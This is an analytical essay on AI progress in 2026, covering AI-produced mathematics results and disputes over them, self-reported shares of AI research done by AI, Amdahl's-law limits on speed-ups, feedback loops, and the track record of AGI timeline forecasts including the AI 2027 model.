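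Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 0.22 × 2^n. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found that version more natural.

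Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that the written version could cite.

A project called First Proof avoids this difficulty by using human referees. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but whose answers they have not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. These problems have short proofs and may be easier than Bloom's.

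By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI had published many of the solutions earlier that month, using a stronger, unreleased model. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before he made the list. The later solutions had no common budget, so they don't show how efficient the new model is. But OpenAI could not have influenced which problems went on the list, so the results are some of the best evidence that AI's ability to do original mathematics rose quickly in 2026.

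### Successes without the failures

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim was mistaken because the model had found solutions already in the literature, which is useful but isn't original mathematics.

OpenAI's next set of ten results was much stronger. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it published in August 2026, presents solutions from an early version of Astra, each with a Lean proof. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost about $2,000, or $200 each.

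That figure is more like the $465 that Astra's two successes cost in Epoch's run than the $20,000 that all 68 attempts cost. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems. OpenAI did not disclose how many failures there were or what they cost.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official statement of the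 problem allows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff organised the work:

1. On 1 September they heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try an unreleased model on all the open ones.
2. They divided copies of the model, called agents, into groups. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to disprove it.
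3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They used another program to collect the groups' most useful findings, and passed these on to other groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

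The agents did far more than fill in details, but people chose the problem and repeatedly redirected the search. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the general approach.

Two others, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had used the approach on the Euler equations. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour concerned the pair's work, but denies that its staff or agents saw any of that work before publication. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The result is very strong evidence of reasoning, but the dispute makes it weaker evidence that the model found a new direction by itself.

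The effort used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gave no price. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* attributes an estimate of about $15 million to Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were in dispute with the company. But the cost of repeating such a search should fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues for six years, a $15 million search will cost less than $4,000.

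Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the result does not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the written proof that mathematicians are studying.

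### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. They include claims about famous questions in many fields. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that the minimum was five, six or seven, so this would leave six or seven.

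Most of the problems were already known, but the origins of some are unclear. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the mathematicians are right, the release contains evidence of a model finding problems as well as solving them.

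OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says such claims are unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the cost of each problem.

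International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI disclosed giving the model about 4,000 problems. If each family represents one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and a family may represent several solved problems. It could be lower if many proofs are wrong or only partial. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

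Lean versions exist for about 42% of the main results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but more papers may prove flawed because experts have not yet reviewed most of them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

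Mathematicians also have trouble reading the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. The model could evidently produce valid mathematics without explaining it well, the reverse of early chatbots' fluent but unsound answers.

Even a correct Lean proof does not guarantee that the result means what a company claims. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147 pages for about a month before releasing them.

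In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit denies that the material solves half of the problem. OpenAI describes another part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit rejects that description because that part has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. He also objects that the committee's assessments mostly compare the Lean code with the written claims. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to judge whether it is the theorem they wanted.

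### How original the solutions are

Some of the solutions combine existing ideas, which Boden calls combinational creativity. Scientific American traced the key step in one of Astra's results to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Other mathematicians' use of an idea is better evidence of its value than a first impression. Quanta Magazine describes a solution that predates Astra's ten results and used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. This is much stronger evidence of creativity than a high score on a test that asks for uses of a brick.

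Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to distinguish a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. Even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Astra did not always use the same argument when it solved a problem more than once. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its six disproofs of problem 74 contained three different arguments.

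Their benchmark does not test whether AI can find good questions. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom they cite, says that coming up with the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. Most of the evidence from mathematics shows models solving problems that people had already stated precisely. The possible exceptions among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will remain hard to assess until the company explains where the questions came from.

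### An enzyme and two research papers

Fields outside mathematics usually have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that account is right, the group chose the subject and supplied at least part of the idea, so the discovery is poor evidence that Claude can do original biology without such help. Claude may still have contributed something important, but to judge that, outsiders would need a dated record of what the group knew, what it told Claude and what Claude added.

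*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) separates these contributions more clearly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so people had chosen the problems and the agents had no published answers to copy. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

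This suggests that running experiments was no longer the main obstacle. It was still difficult to decide which experiments would answer an open-ended question and to interpret their results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have favoured their own way of answering the questions. The models are also older than the one OpenAI used for its October mathematics.

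### AI's share of AI research

For AI, the feedback in Kurzweil's equation would mean models helping to build better models. This could happen without AI replacing researchers. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already produce or select training data for their successors.

The companies that build the models publish the most direct figures.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
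|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | – | Reached, by OpenAI's measurements (September 2026) |

Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its shared software. When Claude "leads" work, people still supervise it. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

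The companies reported all three figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads. The companies know their work better than outsiders do, but they benefit from appearing to be ahead.

Even accurate shares would not measure the speed of progress. Claude could write 80% of the code because engineers now write less, or because Claude produces a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. A share also cannot grow exponentially for long. The share of research that Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%.

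### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 28 days, and the whole is only about 3.6 times faster. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

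| Share of work affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If AI speeds up tasks that take up 80% of a project's time, the whole project can become at most five times faster, even if those tasks become instant. Raising the share to 95% lifts the limit to 20 times. Automating the last few tasks can therefore matter more than speeding up those already automated.

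The 26% row is not a direct estimate for Anthropic, because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, and the company's measure is not a share of researchers' time. The formula also holds the remaining work constant. If people have twice as much AI output to check, the 20 days become 40, and the overall speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.1. But people can move to the slow parts of a project once AI has taken over the fast ones, and AI can make it worthwhile to run experiments that nobody would have attempted before.

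Mathematics already has a bottleneck of this kind. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 submissions. At that ratio, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need more than 550 referees, and many of the manuscripts are probably harder to review than First Proof's short arguments. Formal checking can do part of the work, but someone still has to understand the results before other mathematicians can build on them.

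Commercial software shows a similar gap between activity and results. In a study that MIT Sloan reported on in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding had taken up about 36% of the work. This calculation is only illustrative, because a rise in coding activity does not necessarily mean that coding became faster. Developers still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved, and users may not want more software.

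### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The pace of progress is better evidence of feedback than AI's share of the work. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, even though Claude's share of the work grew so much. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding because it is just under a doubling. By the formula above, making about 53% of the work ten times faster would produce that speed-up. METR's estimate is therefore evidence of real feedback, but of a much smaller effect than one might expect from the rise in code written by Claude.

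Naam is more sceptical, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the gains on standard tests have not carried over to the work AI would have to do better to strengthen the feedback between better AI and faster AI research. Research could still be getting faster overall despite flat scores on a company's hardest tasks, if AI saved enough time on the easier ones.

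Feedback can speed up progress without being strong enough to keep it going. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded that the loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. To see the difference, suppose that an advance helps researchers make a further advance g times as large, which in turn leads to another g times as large as that. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is less than 1

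If g is 0.5, the feedback doubles the value of the original advance and then fades. If g is 0.9, it multiplies that value by ten. If g is 1 or more, each advance leads to another at least as large, and the process continues without added inputs such as extra spending or more researchers.

An even stronger loop would produce hyperbolic growth, as in the feedback equation with p above 1. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape, but nobody knows when those frictions would take effect. A loop that is too weak today could also become stronger. In the simple model, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total by a quarter, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

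## How to judge forecasts of months or years

Nobody can yet calculate when the feedback between AI and AI research will become strong enough to sustain itself. Most published dates for advanced AI therefore come from forecasters' judgement, or from models that include a lot of it. Such dates go back at least to 1950, when Turing estimated that machines would pass his test about 30% of the time by 2000. In 2025, 25 years after that date, GPT-4.5 passed much more often than that in five-minute conversations.

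### Always about twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predictions often differed from one another by fifty years. The most common forecast was that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was the forecast in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they followed much the same pattern.

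One proposed explanation for forecasts of about twenty years is that such a date makes the forecaster's work sound important but falls after their current career ends. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

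Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column they used recorded how a person had arrived at a date, not whether that person was an expert. Kurzweil was in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

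| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The groups clearly differ, but that doesn't show who is right. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it.

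Experts in any field judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict next year's test scores get that feedback much sooner than people who predict AGI for 2045. Armstrong and Sotala also say that people can predict progress fairly well when it needs only money and hard work, but not when it needs a new insight. A forecast that extends the growth of computing power assumes that no insight is missing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 52% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but it shows that researchers do not generally take that assumption for granted.

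### What the dates refer to

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest.

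The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, so this forecast has not always been the same number of years away. However, 18 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular. The latest answers date from December 2024, although AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Only about 10% of the people it contacted replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

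Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that by 2098 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 56-year gap between this date and the one for every task is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that the occupation question also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could be built.

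AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and got 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks alone and 2110 for occupations alone. The headline date can therefore move by decades without any researcher changing their mind. An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), put even odds at around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the 2047 date for tasks, but the older survey asked about an easier target, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

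The table gives recent forecasts beside what would have to happen for each to come true.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
| The same researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI on sale outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
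| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes several set tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional chances were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and interpolating between them gives an overall even-odds date of roughly 2057.

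The institute's panel judges whether AGI has arrived. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, uses fixed rules instead. Fixed rules make a question easier to settle, but they can exclude a system that does most intellectual work well just because it can't assemble a model car. A panel avoids that problem, but its members may disagree about whether a system qualifies.

Forecasts are also easy to misread when a panel judges the outcome. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the institute's panel, originally reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario best matched events, and the average answer was 23%. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero. The institute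 corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

Under a looser definition, AGI may already exist. In the October poll, 22% of researchers said it existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. That definition has no cost limit and doesn't require AI to match the best professionals in every occupation.

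None of these dates is a forecast of when a chatbot will reason or create. A system could reason well for years before it became better and cheaper than people at everything, so someone can expect reasoning within two years and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Predictions about particular abilities can be checked sooner, and several recent ones have underestimated AI. In April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success on METR's test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the tasks completed at that success rate would be by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

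The median expert also gave 2030 as the even-odds date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or five to six months if the horizon doubles every four months and nearly ten if it doubles every seven. If either rate holds, AI will reach eight hours by early 2027.

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 was further off on mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than three years later. Even if that disputed proof doesn't count as AI's own, Astra has solved Erdős conjectures without human help, so the 22-year forecast for publishable theorems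 now looks far too slow.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the same researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. This milestone is easier to check than "AI will be creative", but it tests skill in an existing style, so a song could meet it and still be unoriginal.

These misses do not mean that every predicted date should be earlier. AI has improved fastest on tests with clear answers, so people could expect progress on tests too late and changes to jobs too soon. Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few AI forecasts have come due to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

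### One assumption in the AI 2027 model

In case studies of famous predictions, Armstrong and colleagues found that models did better than expert judgement. But a model can depend just as heavily on someone's guess, as happened with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. The scenario describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. The group presented that year as a plausible date rather than its central forecast.

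The simpler of its two timeline models estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it until it reaches a target length. Two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, chose targets of a month and a half of work and ten years, respectively.

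The group gave a weight of about 45% to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large n is, the total stays below 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years.

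| Months after the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 5 working weeks | 9 million working years |
| 45 | 6 working weeks | infinite |

After a year, a forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart. After three years, they differ by a factor of more than 150.

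In a long critique, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal objected that the group gave little reason for choosing 10% and had not allowed for any uncertainty in it. He also pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on AI's starting horizon. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes still gives an infinite horizon after 45 months.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. This answers the point about nanoseconds but doesn't justify the 10%. They defended that figure by arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. They also expected long tasks to depend increasingly on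 general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on one long task would carry over to others.

The argument from infinity is sound if such an AI will exist by some definite date. But it shows only that growth must accelerate eventually, and the acceleration could begin at tasks of 15 minutes or 15 months. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial at tasks lasting weeks to months, and that the chosen curve was too steep for shorter tasks.

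The critique also exposed a programming error that made AI speed up research by a factor of about 3.1 in the middle of the forecast, where Lifland had intended 1.9. The group paid titotal and another critic $500 each. After all the corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder using Lifland's values moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

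The assumption about doublings matters even more. In the original formula, the wait for an infinite horizon is 4.5 months divided by the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. A reduction of 10% gives 3.75 years, 5% gives 7.5 years and 2% gives nearly 19 years. A researcher at METR made a similar point about the group's later model, in which changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Little data is available to determine its value.

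The forecasts have since proved wrong in both directions. METR's figure of 3.1 hours, published about a year after the scenario, was ahead of both curves in the table, although METR had changed its tasks. But the full model also included AI speeding up research, and with that effect, the faster curve and Jurkovic's central values predicted a horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, about 80 times as long as METR had measured. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

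In titotal's view, nobody should base life decisions on a model like AI 2027's. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school assumes something about when AI will do legal work, even if they never put a number on it. That is a good reason to build models, but not to trust a single date from one. The model is most useful for identifying the assumption that matters most, since people can then look for evidence about it.

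### Turning a vague claim into a test

The forecast "AI will reason within two years" can't be proved wrong as worded, because AI already reasons by some standards and may never do so by others. To make such a claim testable, its supporters and critics should agree in advance on seven things. The table lists them for one claim about reasoning and one about creativity.

| What to specify | "AI will reason within two years" | "AI will soon be creative" |
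|---|---|---|
| Ability | Find the cause of an engineering failure from incomplete, conflicting evidence | Write a complete short story that is both new and good |
| Unfamiliar test | 100 case files from accident investigations whose findings are not yet public | 100 themes that a panel invents on the day, with nobody editing the stories or choosing between drafts |
| Success rate | The right main cause on the first attempt in at least 80 cases | Judges prefer the AI story in at least half the pairs, and the AI stories are no more alike than the human ones |
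| Cost limit | Five times the cost of the human work | The human writer's fee, including the cost of discarded drafts |
| Human comparison | At least as accurate as the median of ten experienced investigators with a week per case | Writers who have published in leading literary magazines |
| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Judge | Three outside investigators who compare the answers with the official findings, without knowing which are AI's | Editors who do not know who wrote each story, after a search for copied text |

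The reasoning test uses accident investigations because AI has already mastered many tests with answer keys. A program can't check conclusions drawn from the case files by applying a rule, but graders can eventually compare them with an official finding. That finding can be wrong, which is one reason to compare AI with human investigators instead of requiring a perfect score.

The number of test cases matters too. A system that is right 70% of the time would, by luck, score at least 80% on about 38% of ten-case tests but only about 2% of 100-case tests.

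The creativity test limits how similar the stories can be because a chatbot could otherwise win many comparisons with variations on one good story. It also requires complete stories, so the chatbot has to devise a plot.

Armstrong and Sotala note that a clarified prediction is often less informative about the future than the original seemed. For example, an AI that passed the accident test might still reason badly about law or medicine. Anyone who thinks the test doesn't measure what they meant by reasoning should therefore say so, and propose another, before the results come in.

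### How much a piece of evidence should count

Even a good test rarely settles a forecast, so people need a way to decide how far to change their minds. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, provides one:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true)/(chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that someone sees a 30% chance that reliable reasoning is near. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so here they are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. This person also thinks chatbots would be fluent with a probability of 95% if reasoning were near and 80% if it were not. Seeing fluent text multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. The new odds are 0.51, which is a probability of 34%.

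Now suppose the evidence is a strong result on an unfamiliar test, which has a 60% probability if reasoning is near and 15% if it isn't. The result is four times as likely in the first case, so the odds that reasoning is near rise to 1.71 and the probability to 63%.

| Invented example | Chance if reasoning is near | Chance if it is not | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
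| Chatbots write fluently | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| A model does well on an unfamiliar test | 60% | 15% | 63% | 17% |

With these numbers, fluent text hardly raises the estimate, but a lack of fluency would have cut the estimate to 10%. This difference may partly explain why fluency seems so persuasive. People reasonably expected a thinking machine to write well, then assumed that only a thinking machine could.

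Two pieces of evidence of the stronger kind would raise a 30% probability to 87% only if they were independent. High scores on two mathematics contests are not independent, because the same training produces both. Someone who multiplied the odds separately for every contest would soon be almost certain, despite learning little after the first result.

### Findings that would separate fast progress from slow

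The most useful findings are much more likely under one view than the other. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI completes multi-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

"Substantially automates" needs a definition, because companies already report very different shares of work done by AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of its research work. By that measure, AI passed 50% long ago, but Claude "led" only 26% of the work in August. The paper also reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress". If outsiders could check that, it would be better evidence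 than any share of the work.

The thresholds in the following table are judgements. They are far enough apart that many results would fall between them, and those results should change few people's views.

| Question | Counts for rapid gains | Counts against | Why it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning:** new kinds of test | On two new kinds of test in a row, a model gets at least half the human score in the first week | First-week scores stay below 10% through 2028, even if they rise later | Developers cannot train for a format that nobody has seen |
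| **Reasoning:** open questions | Expert referees accept at least 10 of 20 AI answers to unpublished research questions | They accept no more than 2 of 20 at the end of 2028 | No program can mark these answers, so success would show that the gains extend beyond checkable problems |
| **Reasoning:** long tasks | The 80% time horizon exceeds 80 hours by the end of 2027 | It is still below 12 hours | From 3.1 hours in spring 2026, a four-month doubling time gives about 100 hours and a seven-month one about 22 |
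| **Creativity:** fiction | In two independent studies, experts prefer complete AI stories at least half the time, with no author's style to copy | They still prefer them less than 30% of the time at the end of 2028 | A complete story needs invention as well as polished prose |
| **Creativity:** research ideas | After researchers try 100 AI ideas and 100 expert ideas, the AI ideas score at least half a point higher out of 10 | The AI ideas score higher beforehand but no higher afterwards | Experiments expose ideas that only sound good |
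| **Creativity:** new concepts | Five independent groups publish work that builds on a concept AI introduced without a request for it | No group has done so by the end of 2028 | Other people's use shows value, and no human question supplied the concept |
| **Self-reinforcing progress:** pace | A company's rate of progress doubles within a year while its spending and staff grow no faster than before | The rate falls back to its 2023–2025 level even though AI leads more than half the research | AI's share of the work can rise without speeding up progress, and extra spending can speed it up without AI |
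| **Self-reinforcing progress:** whole projects | In a randomised trial, teams without AI take at least three times as long | They take less than 1.3 times as long | The total time includes checking, waiting and other work that AI may not speed up |
| **Self-reinforcing progress:** strength of the loop | Three AI-assisted advances in a row each lead to another at least as large, with other inputs held steady | Each leads to one less than half as large | A loop can sustain itself only if its gains do not shrink at each step |
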